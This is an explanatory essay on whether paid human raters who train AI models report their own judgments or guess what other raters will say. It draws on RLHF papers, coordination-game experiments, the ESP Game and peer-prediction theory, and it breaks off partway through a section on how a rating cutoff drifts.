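# Do human raters report their own judgment or guess what other raters will say?

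## How ratings train AI models, and four reasons raters agree

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge the models' output. A rater, also called an annotator or labeler, may read two answers to a question and pick the better one, or mark a comment as offensive or harmless. Developers use many thousands of these judgments to train a model. They usually treat each judgment as the rater's own, meaning the answer that person would give if nobody else's answer mattered.

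Other people's answers often matter to a rater. A company may check raters against one another, pay more to those who agree with their colleagues, or drop those who disagree too often with a reviewer. Any pay, penalty or standing that depends on agreement is a matching incentive, which gives a rater a reason to report what others will probably say. Economists have thought about this kind of reasoning since the 1930s. There is little direct evidence of it in commercial rating work, and much of what researchers know comes from experiments on people who aren't commercial raters.

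### From one rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known training method that uses these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The models are long out of date, but the description is unusually detailed and the basic steps have not changed much.

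OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. A language model wrote several outputs for the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI showed contractors four to nine outputs at a time, rather than two, to collect comparisons faster. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a number. Training adjusts this model to give the preferred output a higher number than the rejected one. Finally, they trained the language model itself, called the policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No human needs to read the outputs at this stage. If the reward model has picked up some habit of the raters, good or bad, the policy will learn to write outputs that fit that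 habit.

When several people judge the same pair of outputs, developers have to decide how to handle disagreements before training the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives majority rule as one way to merge the choices. The alternative is to keep the proportions, so that the reward model learns, for example, that 60% of raters chose the first output. A majority vote discards the proportions, so two votes against one produces the same training label as three votes against none. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it rarely had disagreements to merge. But a single label doesn't show whether a second rater would have disagreed.

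Training on ratings assumes that a rater's choices reveal what the rater wants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption formally. In the usual model, the human has desires consistent with some reward function, and the feedback depends on that human, the example they are shown, and random noise. The paper traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn a person's goals from their behavior.

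The formula has no separate term for what the rater expects other raters to say. Random noise is a fairly minor problem because independent errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but a guess that many raters share does not. Casper and colleagues point out that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they collected depended partly on the instructions and on raters being paid. Specialists therefore know that the assumption is a simplification, but the standard method still builds it in.

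### The beauty contest and the focal point

In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to people entering a newspaper competition. Entrants picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average preference of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she thinks the others will like. But the others are doing the same thing, so she has to predict their predictions. Keynes called this the "third degree" and suspected that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. He acknowledged that a few serious-minded investors instead buy on their honest view of a company's long-term prospects. A rater whose pay depends only on agreement has less reason to rely on her own judgment, because there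 are no later company profits to prove her right when she disagrees with the others.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people who are all guessing about one another reach the same answer by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out and that each person expects the others to notice too. He asked what he called an unscientific sample to name heads or tails, with a prize only if their partner named the same side, and 36 people said heads while 6 said tails. Told to meet a stranger in New York with no agreed place or time, an absolute majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The focal point depends on who is guessing. When Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, asked him about the New York puzzle, Schelling explained that students in 1950s New England used to meet their dates at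 the station's information desk. Later students almost never chose Grand Central.

One of Schelling's puzzles closely resembles a rater's position. Respondents saw the results of a first ballot, in which Robinson had 29 votes, Jones had 28 and three other candidates trailed. They had no interest in who won and would earn a reward only for voting with the majority on the second ballot. Twenty of 22 voted for Robinson because of his one-vote lead. In another version, Robinson and Jones were tied, and 16 of 18 people chose Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list. Nearly all respondents agreed in each version, for reasons unrelated to the candidates' merits.

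Puzzles like these are coordination games, situations in which each player gains by choosing what the others choose. The players' interests need not line up completely. In another of Schelling's games, two people, A and B, name heads or tails without communicating, for these prizes:

| | B names heads | B names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A names heads** | A gets $3, B gets $2 | Neither gets anything |
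| **A names tails** | Neither gets anything | A gets $2, B gets $3 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. B would prefer that they both name tails, but 15 of the 22 people who played B named heads. This was sensible because 16 of the 22 people who played A named heads, so a B who named heads could expect about $1.45, and a B who named tails about 82 cents. A rater comparing two model outputs is in B's position if they prefer the second but think most colleagues will choose the first. The rater then does better by reporting the first.

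### Four causes of agreement

Suppose a hundred raters compare two outputs and ninety choose the first. Those ninety may all have noticed that the second gets a date wrong, or they may all find the first nicer to read. Developers who see high agreement generally hope it has a cause like these.

Raters may also agree because they followed the same written rules. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much, even on a question as simple as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. They suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Raters can follow such an instruction honestly, but their agreement then reflects the instruction and doesn't show that people like hedging.

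Raters may also agree because they copied. If they can see earlier answers, some will go along with them, whether or not anyone pays them to match. This is called herding, and it can be reasonable, since an earlier rater may have noticed something that a later one missed.

Finally, raters may agree because they guessed what the others would say, without seeing their answers. Each rater might expect the others to pick the longer output, the more polite one, or the one at the top of the screen.

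Each of these explanations produces the same ninety votes in the ratings that developers receive. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one condition at a time and check whether the raters' answers change.

| Why the raters agree | What the experimenter changes | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| They see the same truth or share a taste | Takes away any reward for matching, hides other answers and leaves out detailed rules | Agreement survives |
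| They follow the same written rules | Gives a random half of the raters different rules | Answers shift with the rules |
| They copy answers they have seen | Shows some raters planted answers | Answers shift toward the planted ones |
| They guess what unseen others will say | Pays a random half for matching and the rest a flat rate | Answers shift with the pay |

The causes can also work together, so a real experiment is more likely to show that each explains some of the agreement than that one explains all of it.

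The simplest way to study guessing is to ask two groups different questions. NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011) reports that the Planet Money team did this with about 12,000 people, who watched videos of a kitten, a slow loris and a baby polar bear. Half picked the animal they found cutest, and the other half picked the one they thought everyone else would find cutest. In the first group, 50% picked the kitten, 27% the loris and 23% the bear, according to Lambert's *Planet Money on Kittens, Keynes, and the Stock Market* (2011). Among the guessers, about 76% picked the kitten, 15% the loris and 10% the bear. If the two groups had similar tastes, at least a quarter of the guessers named an animal that was not their own favorite. One guesser, a listener named Marla Wood, preferred the loris but picked the kitten.

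The guessers were right about the winner, but anyone who treated their votes as their own preferences would have overestimated the kitten's support by half and underestimated the loris's by nearly half.

Lambert, who had taken part, objected that the experiment did not test Keynes's claim about investors, because the experimenters had told the guessers to guess. The same objection applies to raters, who normally get no instruction to predict their colleagues' answers. A better design would add a third group that is asked only "which is cutest?" but is paid for matching. The payment has little effect if this group answers like the people who gave their own taste, but if it answers like the guessers, people are guessing without being told to. This group would also be closer to the newspaper contest, because its members would be trying to match others who are doing the same.

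Even this design is informative only for items on which a fair number of people believe they are in the minority. If people like the kitten best and also expect everyone else to, all three groups give the same answer, and the experimenter learns nothing about why.

### What agreement scores measure

Developers often summarize their ratings by measuring inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported raw agreement of about 73% among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data.

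Raw agreement flatters raters who favor one answer, because they will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer at their usual rate but chose independently of the other. Suppose two raters each answer A on 80% of items and B on 20%, and they agree on 80% of items. By chance they would both say A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Their 80% agreement is only 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

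Suppose that both raters answer A every time, without reading anything. Their raw agreement is 100%, but we learn nothing about the items from their answers. If their pay depends on matching, this pattern is also stable, because a rater who starts answering honestly will only lose matches. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. We can detect this case with kappa, which is undefined here because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

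Raters can pass that check without judging quality. Suppose both raters always choose the longer output, and the longer output is A half the time. They agree on every item, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 1, the maximum. Their ratings show which output is longer, and reflect quality only where it happens to go with length. Kappa corrects for the agreement that independent raters would reach by chance, but it can't correct for agreement that comes from a shared guess, because that guess makes their ratings dependent.

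### What the rater is there to do

Whether guessing is a fault depends on what the developers wanted from the rater, which Coyne argues they seldom make explicit. Coyne distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the developers' judgment, answering as they would if they had time to look at every case. A rater may give evidence, either about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (do people here find this word offensive?). Or a rater may have some authority over how the system behaves, as a member of a representative group that Coyne likens to a "mini-legislature".

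Guessing what other raters will say does the least damage in the extension role, where raters are supposed to predict an answer anyway, though it should be the designers' answer. Designers can catch the difference with gold questions, which are test items whose answers they have fixed in advance. Coyne sees no reason why designers shouldn't overrule a rater who gets their view wrong.

Evidence about facts is more fragile because its value depends on raters judging independently. If eleven raters judge separately and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead report the answer they expect from the rest, the majority is only as reliable as that one expected answer. Ten of the raters then add no information, although the ratings still score very well on any measure of agreement.

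The case is less clear when ratings serve as evidence of a community's views. Coyne accepts that developers may properly ask raters whether most people would find something offensive, and a rater who then thinks about other people is doing what was asked. But developers who want to know how opinion divides should ask people for their own views, because guesses concentrate on the most popular answer, as they did in the kitten example. Coyne considers agreement scores inappropriate both here and in the authority role, because a representative group should disagree about as much as the population does.

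In the authority role, a guess defeats the purpose of asking. The rater's answer counts because of whom she represents. If she votes as she expects the majority to vote, the majority's view is counted again and her own group's view is left out. The designers can't fix this afterwards by giving minority raters more weight, because those raters' answers now look like everyone else's.

Many raters could not say which of these roles they have. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves open whether a labeler should apply company policy, the community's standards or her own. He thinks this kind of vagueness may partly explain why agreement in the field is often low. Rewarding raters for matching each other would probably raise agreement even if the designers never said whose standard they wanted, since a rater who doesn't know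 which standard to apply can use the one she expects her colleagues to use.

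## Laboratory games: choosing for oneself against choosing what others choose

Economists have measured how much people's answers change when they are rewarded for matching others. Their subjects were mostly students, and the questions were much simpler than comparing two model outputs, but the same experimental design would suit a study of raters.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran the best-known version. They asked 88 people simply to give an answer to questions such as "name a flower" or "name a year". Another 90 people answered the same questions, but earned a reward if an unseen partner gave the same answer. Wang (2024), in the lecture slides *Coordination*, lists the most common answer in each group:

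| Question | Top answer when people just picked | Top answer when matching paid |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| Color | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| Number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |
| Gender | Him (53.4%) | Him (84.4%) |
| Boy's name | John (9.1%) | John (50.0%) |
| Date | December 25 (5.7%) | December 25 (44.4%) |
| Flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |

The columns differ only in the reward for matching, so if the two groups were alike to begin with, the gap between them shows the reward's effect. For flowers, about 35 in 100 people would have named a rose without the reward, and 67 in 100 did so with it, so at least 31 in 100 switched from another flower. The number who were thinking about their partner is probably higher, because some people who would have picked a rose anyway may still have chosen it to match.

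The reward also made matches far more common. Two people trying to match would both have said John 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% (0.091 × 0.091) for two people who just picked a boy's name.

For the year, the number and the color, the top answer changed. This is worse than what happened with the kitten videos, where the guessers exaggerated the favorite's lead but named the right animal. Anyone who saw only the matchers' answers would conclude that people asked for a color mostly think of red, when the most common free choice was blue. The shift was more striking for the year. No year drew more than 8% of the free pickers, so at least 53 in 100 of the matchers moved to 1990. This is probably because 1990 was the current year, or close to it, while 1971 was a typical birth year for the students, which comes to mind easily but is a poor choice for matching a stranger.

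### How people find the answer others will give

There are several accounts of how people manage this. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces one family to the philosopher David Lewis, who tried in 1969 to explain the results of Schelling's puzzles. Lewis suggested that people may pick whatever stands out when they have no better reason to choose. Or they may pick it because they expect others to do so, or because they expect others to expect it, and so on. Mehta and colleagues say that an answer has "primary salience" for a person if it simply comes to mind, and "secondary salience" if the person expects it to come to mind for somebody else.

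In the rival account, called team reasoning, a player looks for a rule that would work well if everyone followed it, such as "choose the odd one out". The rule can lead to an answer that nobody would pick for its own sake. Wang gives the example of choosing among Bern, Barbados, Honolulu and Florida. A person asked to pick one might say Florida, and might guess that a partner would too. But if both are trying to match, Bern is the better answer because it's the only one that isn't a warm place by the sea.

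The choice of roses fits all of these accounts, but the choice of red is harder to explain. If the matchers had correctly predicted what people pick when left alone, they would have written blue. Perhaps they misjudged other people's first thoughts, or used some rule that favors red. We can't tell which from these two groups, because nobody was asked to guess what the free pickers had chosen.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) added that missing condition. Some people picked an option, some guessed what a partner had picked, and some tried to pick the same option as a partner. The options drifted around the computer screen so that nobody could match by taking the first on the list. If people match by predicting each other's picks, the answers should look the same in all three conditions. If they use team reasoning, the odd one out should be popular only when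 they try to match.

The experimenters got both results, in different countries. One game in the Netherlands offered Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, of which only Mannheim isn't a capital. Only 17% guessed that a partner would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match. The odd one out was the most common choice in 12 of 14 such games. In England, people choosing among Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome favored Paris over Calais, the odd one out: 51% guessed that a partner would pick Paris, and 61% chose it when trying to match. Bardsley and colleagues were impressed that each group had settled on a shared way of thinking.

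Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) reach a less favorable conclusion in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They gave undergraduates in San Diego three shuffled cards, two with American presidents and one with a Chinese city, and offered $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. A separate group could earn the $5 through an easier task, agreeing on the card that was different from the others.

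| Cards | Chose the city when guessing a partner's pick | Chose the city to match | Chose the city when asked for the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |

When the presidents were obscure, most people realized they could match by choosing the city. They stopped choosing it when the presidents were famous, even though nearly everyone could pick out the odd card when asked to. Two players shown Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai would have matched about a third of the time, the same as if they had chosen at random.

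I take this as a useful corrective to the picture of people as natural mind readers.

A reward for matching produces agreement only when one option stands out, and people can split between several famous ones. This happened in 1989, when *GAMES* magazine asked readers to choose a president from nine celebrities and drew a prize winner from those who chose the most popular one. According to Wang, Bill Cosby got 1,489 votes, but Lee Iacocca got 1,155 and Pee-wee Herman 656.

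### How many steps ahead people think

Keynes thought some people reason several steps ahead about one another's choices. His newspaper contest can't show whether they do, because someone who thinks one step ahead may pick the same faces as someone who thinks five steps ahead. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) used a game in which each further step of reasoning leads to a different number.

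Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100. The winner was whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average, and won 20 German marks, then about $13. Suppose the multiple is one half. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and says 25. Someone who expects the others to reason that way says 12.5, and someone a step further on says 6.25. In general, a person who reasons $n$ steps from a starting point of 50, with a multiple of $p$, chooses

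$$50 \times p^n$$

When $p$ is below 1, the only stable outcome is for everyone to choose 0, because if everyone chose the same higher number, a player could win by choosing a lower one.

Nobody chose 0 in the first round, whether the multiple was one half or two thirds, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average was about 27 when the multiple was one half and 37 when it was two thirds. In both versions, almost half the choices were close to the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning would give, and across all Nagel's sessions only 6–10% matched three or more steps. The other choices were more scattered, so the step model describes only part of what people did.

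Stopping early was often sensible. With a multiple of one half, the winning number was about 13.5, close to what a player would choose after two steps of reasoning. A player who stopped at two steps would have done better than one who reasoned all the way to 0.

The groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. Choices fell quickly, and in the last round of the one-half sessions, more than half the players chose a number below 1. The most common choice was still about two steps down from the previous round's average, so players weren't reasoning more deeply. Nagel found that a simpler rule explained most of the changes, in which players adjusted downward if they had aimed too high and upward if they had aimed too low.

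Rating is closer to Keynes's contest, where the multiple is 1 and shallow reasoning is enough. A rater who expects most colleagues to prefer the longer output, and then supposes that they expect the same, still arrives at the longer output. Feedback could have a similar effect to the one in Nagel's game. Raters who regularly see their agreement scores could drift toward a common answer through small corrections, without any of them working out a strategy. That is an inference from the game, since Nagel did not study raters.

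### When the players want different things

In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, players had no reason to prefer matching on roses to matching on tulips. Coordination gets harder when each player has a favorite outcome.

Wang describes a 1990 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross in which two players each chose option 1 or option 2 and had a chance of winning a small cash prize only if they chose different options. The player who chose 2 then had a 60% chance of winning, and the player who chose 1 had a 20% chance. Each player therefore wanted to choose 2 while the other chose 1. In the last 11 rounds, both players chose the same option and won nothing in 97 of 165 pairings (59%), compared with the 50% expected if they had each flipped a coin.

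Letting one player send a message first cut the failures to 4%, and the outcome nearly always favored the sender. When both could send messages, 42% of pairings still failed. When the players knew that one of them had moved first but the other couldn't see the move, failures fell to 34%, mostly because the second player gave way.

This game had no neutral label like "heads" for the players to settle on, so it doesn't show how much a conflict weakens an existing focal point. In Schelling's version of heads or tails with unequal prizes, most people in both roles still named heads. But the prizes were $3 and $2, a much milder conflict than in this game, and most later evidence that labels help people coordinate comes from games in which the players' interests coincide. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found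 that players more readily chose the outcome that was best for them as a team when it also gave more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

A matching bonus pays the same whichever answer the raters agree on, so it creates no such conflict unless they also care which answer is chosen. A rater who finds two poems equally good is in much the same position as someone asked to name a flower, but one who thinks one of two medical answers is dangerous has a reason not to choose it even if the others do.

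### Which rating tasks resemble these games

"Name a flower" has no right answer, and a person who writes "rose" to match a partner hasn't lied. Raters, however, are normally asked what they think, so a rater who reports something else has to be willing to misreport. The laboratory subjects also knew what they were supposed to do, like the guessers in the kitten experiment. These experiments therefore show that people can guess one another's answers when asked to, but not how often raters choose to do so.

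A small calculation shows where the temptation would be greatest. Suppose a rater prefers the second of two outputs, but expects a share $q$ of colleagues to choose the first. A bonus $b$ is paid for matching one colleague drawn at random. Reporting the first output earns $qb$ on average and reporting the second earns $(1-q)b$, so misreporting brings in an extra

$$(2q - 1)\,b$$

Suppose a rater prefers the second output but earns a 10-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Choosing the first output instead raises the expected bonus by 2 cents if the rater expects 60% of colleagues to choose it, and by 8 cents if the rater expects 90%. A rater who would give up 5 cents to answer honestly switches to the first output once the expected share passes 75%.

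Close calls and matters of taste are the rating tasks most like the games. A rater who can barely choose between two jokes, two tones of voice or two summaries of equal accuracy loses almost nothing by reporting the expected favorite, so even a small bonus for matching could decide the answer. Raters may match on a cue that has nothing to do with quality. Position on a list is an easy one, which is why Bardsley and colleagues kept their options moving and Gneezy and Rottenstreich had people shuffle their cards. A rating company can remove that cue by showing the outputs in a different order to each rater, but raters can still match on length and politeness.

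Rating plain errors is much less like playing the games. If one answer gives the wrong year for a famous battle, a rater who spots the mistake will usually expect colleagues to spot it too. The rater will then give the same report whether answering honestly or trying to match the others. The same is true for instructions that anyone can check, such as a limit of 100 words.

Errors that are hard to see fall somewhere in between, and an experiment that Wang attributes to Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) suggests why they may be a problem. People tried to choose the same item in a picture as a partner. They could choose one of a few items of a rare kind, or a single item that was odd in size or color. When the oddity was obvious, around 80–90% chose it. In one version with a subtle oddity, about 55% of people noticed it but only 23% chose it, although it offered a slightly better chance of matching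 than the two rare items did. Many of those who noticed it presumably doubted that their partner had. A rater who catches a mistake deep in a long proof, and whose pay depends on agreeing with less careful colleagues, has the same reason to doubt that the others saw it.

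## The ESP Game: image labels earned by matching a stranger

In 2003, thousands of people began playing an online game much like "name a flower", except that players saw a picture and their answers had a practical use. The computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish wanted labels for the images on the web, which software could not yet recognize, and hoped people would provide the labels for fun.

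The ESP Game, described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004), paired two strangers at random and showed them the same image. Each typed words without seeing the other's. Once both had typed the same word, it became a label for the image and the pair moved on. They had two and a half minutes to label 15 images, and they earned points for every match and a large bonus for finishing the set.

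The instructions told players only to "think like each other" and type the same word, not to describe the image. Since the two players were strangers with only the image in common, the easiest way to match was to type something related to it.

Many pairs agreed first on very general words, such as "man". The game therefore made each agreed word "taboo" for that image, so later pairs couldn't use it. With "purse", "bag", "brown" and "handbag" ruled out, players had to think harder. The game displayed up to six taboo words at a time.

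In four months, 13,630 unpaid players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Thirty-three played more than 1,000 games each. Google licensed the idea for its own version, the Google Image Labeler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) puts the total by July 2008 at over 50 million labels from at least 200,000 players.

The labels were accurate. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people 20 images with six labels each, and on average they would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. They found an irrelevant label on only about one image in ten. Another 15 people typed six words of their own for each image, and the three most common were always among the game's labels. So rewarding players for matching can produce accurate labels, even when nobody asks them for the truth. The second test is lenient, however, because it checks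 only the most common words and ignores the more specific ones that one or two people typed and the game missed.

### Labels a program could guess without the picture

In *Computer Scientists Pull a Tom Sawyer To Finish Grunt Work*, Gomes (2007) wrote that such games tend to produce the "lowest common denominator of responses". Dan Ellis, a Columbia University researcher working on a similar game for music, told Gomes that he had quickly learned to avoid clever terms and use basic ones.

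In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) found the same tendency in about 14,500 images from Google's version. Of the images labeled "guy", 81% were also labeled "man". More than a tenth of the taboo words were colors. A player who recognized an oak had little reason to type "oak", because a stranger was much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

To find out how predictable the labels were, they wrote a program that played the game without looking at the picture. It used only the image's taboo words, which Google called "off-limits", and counts of which labels had appeared together on other images. For a set $T$ of taboo words, it scored each possible next word $t$ by

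$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t) \prod_{s \in T} P(s \mid t)$$

The first term is how common $t$ is as a label. Each taboo word $s$ has its own term, which is the share of images labeled $t$ on which $s$ had come before $t$, adjusted so that word pairs that never appeared together in the program's data didn't score zero. This is a naive Bayes model, a very simple language model that treats each taboo word as a separate clue. On one image with the taboo words "car" and "suv", the program tried "wheels", then "vehicle", then "truck", which matched a label from its human partner.

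Over 205 games and 1,335 images, the program matched its human partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. The matching word was typically the second or third that the partner had entered, so the program wasn't relying on people who typed long lists.

The program needed the taboo words. Its two success rates imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the images without them. So the first people to label an image supplied information that word statistics couldn't, but later players often added little. The taboo list may even have made it easier to match on predictable words, because it gave both players the same hints.

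Players often had better words to offer. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each word was in bits, where a word with $k$ bits is one to which the model gave a 1 in $2^k$ chance. A player's first suggestion averaged 8.7 bits, and the fifth and later ones averaged 11.7, so the later words were about eight times less expected. But a round ended at the first match, so many of these words never became labels. (Surprise is not the same as quality, of course. A random word would also score well.)

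None of this evidence separates the effect of the reward from habit, because people who simply describe a picture may also start with "man" and "sky". A clean test would ask one group to describe the images and another to match a partner's labels, a comparison Mehta and colleagues made with flowers and years.

Harris (2020), in *ClueMeIn*, came fairly close by changing what players earned points for. Sixteen students played a replica of the ESP Game with 473 images. Another 24 played a game with the same images in which one player gave clues to help a partner pick the right picture from several similar ones, and earned more points for unusual clues. Harris then asked other people to identify images from the labels. They chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the ESP labels and 88.7% with the clues. The clue game had an advantage in this comparison because it had produced more than twice as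 many labels per image, and because the comparison used sets of similar pictures, such as sailboats, for which general words are least useful. Still, the direction of the result fits what Ellis noticed in his own play.

### Why common words win

Jain and Parkes show that the game can produce dull labels even when players aren't lazy. In their model, each player chooses how hard to think. A low-effort player draws a fixed number of words from the most common ones that fit the image, and a high-effort player draws the same number from all the words that fit, including rare ones. Players also choose the order in which to type their words. They want to match as early as possible, because the clock is running, and they don't care which word they match on.

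Jain and Parkes prove that, unless all words are equally common, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose low effort and type their most common words first. Low effort is also the better choice against a high-effort partner who types common words first, because a list of common words is more likely to overlap with the partner's list. The model doesn't penalize effort, so even players who enjoy thinking hard would do better in the game by typing common words such as "tree".

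If players instead earn more for rarer words and no longer care about speed, typing rare words first becomes an equilibrium. Suppose both have thought of "tree" and "oak". They match on "tree" if they type common words first, but on the higher-scoring "oak" if they type rare words first. If only one of them has thought of "oak", they can still match on "tree" a moment later.

Players also have to make the effort to think of rare words. Jain and Parkes show that this high effort can be an equilibrium if each word is worth a fixed number of points more than the word one rank more common. This assumes that word frequencies roughly follow the pattern found in English, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. But low effort remains an equilibrium too, so the new scores don't guarantee good labels. To rank the words, the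 designer also has to know which ones fit the image, which is what the game is used to find out. Jain and Parkes suggest adding points later, as more players reveal more words.

Google tried a milder version, with 50 to 150 points per match depending on how specific the word was. This seems to have made little difference to the best strategy. When Robertson and colleagues had their program aim for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time. They proposed awarding points in proportion to how surprising a word was, or delaying some matches, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" only after ten seconds.

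### What both players know

The ESP Game is an example of output agreement, which rewards two people according to how closely their answers agree. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, concluded that, whatever the question, such rewards can draw out common knowledge, meaning that both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

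Waggoner and Chen give the example of a picture of a woodcock. One player recognizes the species, while the other can see that it is a bird but can't tell a woodcock from a thrush. Their common knowledge is therefore only that the picture shows a bird. If both answer from that common knowledge, both write "bird", and neither can gain by changing their answer. Waggoner and Chen prove that an equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge exists for any question and any pair of players.

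This is a problem for anyone who hires experts, because a doctor paid to match people with no medical training has a reason to report only what those people would also notice. Pairing doctors with doctors helps because they share more knowledge, but the labels still leave out what only one specialist can see.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can guarantee more detailed answers than output agreement does if the payer can't check the answers and makes no assumptions about what the players know. In their proof, one player knows something in more detail than the other. The second player's report can't confirm the extra detail, so the payer has no basis for rewarding it. Economists have designed rules for crowd workers that do better than output agreement, but those rules rely on assumptions about how people's knowledge is related.

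Waggoner and Chen also prove that practically every payment rule of this kind has uninformative equilibria, in which people give the same answers whatever they see. Von Ahn and Dabbish had worried about this in their own game, where players might all agree to type "a" for every image. They thought this unlikely among randomly paired strangers, but planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to match. If they saw one, they would pair players with recordings of earlier games, where typing "a" would not produce a match.

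Within a month of the launch of Google's version in 2006, some players began typing words such as "abrasives", "carcinoma" and "congenita" whatever the picture showed. Players could see their partner's words after each round, so others learned the list and joined in without needing to agree on a plan, some for the joke and some for the points. Google had filtered out the words by February 2007.

### Yes or no, paid for a match

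Many rating tasks offer only two answers. Suppose a rater must label a model's response "harmful" or "fine", and earns 10 cents if a randomly chosen peer gives the same label. She thinks the response is harmful but expects only 40% of her peers to label it that way. She therefore expects to earn an average of 4 cents if she answers "harmful" and 6 cents if she answers "fine".

If her peers answer honestly, honesty pays her only when she thinks a peer more likely than not saw what she saw. For honesty to be an equilibrium, this has to be true of both answers:

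$$\Pr(\text{peer sees harm} \mid \text{rater sees harm}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$\Pr(\text{peer sees no harm} \mid \text{rater sees no harm}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first condition can fail even among competent raters. A rater's own reaction is evidence of how others will react, but when harm is rare, that evidence may be too weak to make agreement likely. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, and each rater independently notices the harm in 60% of those and wrongly sees harm in 4% of the rest. A rater who sees harm is right 62.5% of the time. The chance that a peer sees it too is 0.625 × 0.60 + 0.375 × 0.04 = 39%, which is about four times the usual rate but still less than half.

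A rater who sees nothing wrong can expect a peer to agree about 94% of the time, so honestly answering "fine" carries little risk. The payment therefore discourages only reports of harm, even though most of them would be correct.

One rater's misreporting can also undermine another's incentive to report honestly. Waggoner and Chen give an example with abstract symbols, which can be translated into ratings. An expert recognizes every harmful response, while a layperson notices only blatant harm, and the expert can't tell which harmful responses the layperson would notice.

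| The response is | Share of responses | Expert sees | Layperson sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40% | No harm | No harm |
| Subtly harmful | 35% | Harm | No harm |
| Blatantly harmful | 25% | Harm | Harm |

Suppose the layperson starts out honest and says "fine" whenever nothing looks wrong. When the expert sees harm, the chance that the layperson has noticed it is 25 / (35 + 25) = 42%, so the expert is more likely to match by saying "fine". Once the expert says "fine" every time, the layperson can match only by doing the same. The two raters then always agree, but 60% of their labels are wrong, and for 25% of all responses they both say "fine" despite being certain that the response is harmful.

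The expert has to think one step ahead to get there and the layperson two, which is about as far as most of Nagel's players went. But both also need a good idea of what the other can and can't see, which real raters may not have. Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads back to the answer based on common knowledge when the question asks for an average, such as the expected number of cells in a microscope image, and pay falls with the squared distance between the two answers. They find no such guarantee when the question asks which outcome is most likely, as a harmful-or-fine label does.

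### How a cutoff drifts

Harm is usually a matter of degree, so a rater choosing between "harm" and "no harm" has to decide how harmful a response must be to count as "harm". *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies how paying raters for matching each other affects that decision.

In the main example, raters grade essays as high or low. Each rater's impression is a number equal to the essay's quality, which is the same for all raters, plus that rater's own error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve centered on 0, with the same spread. The organizer announces a cutoff, and raters should answer "high" if their impression is above it.

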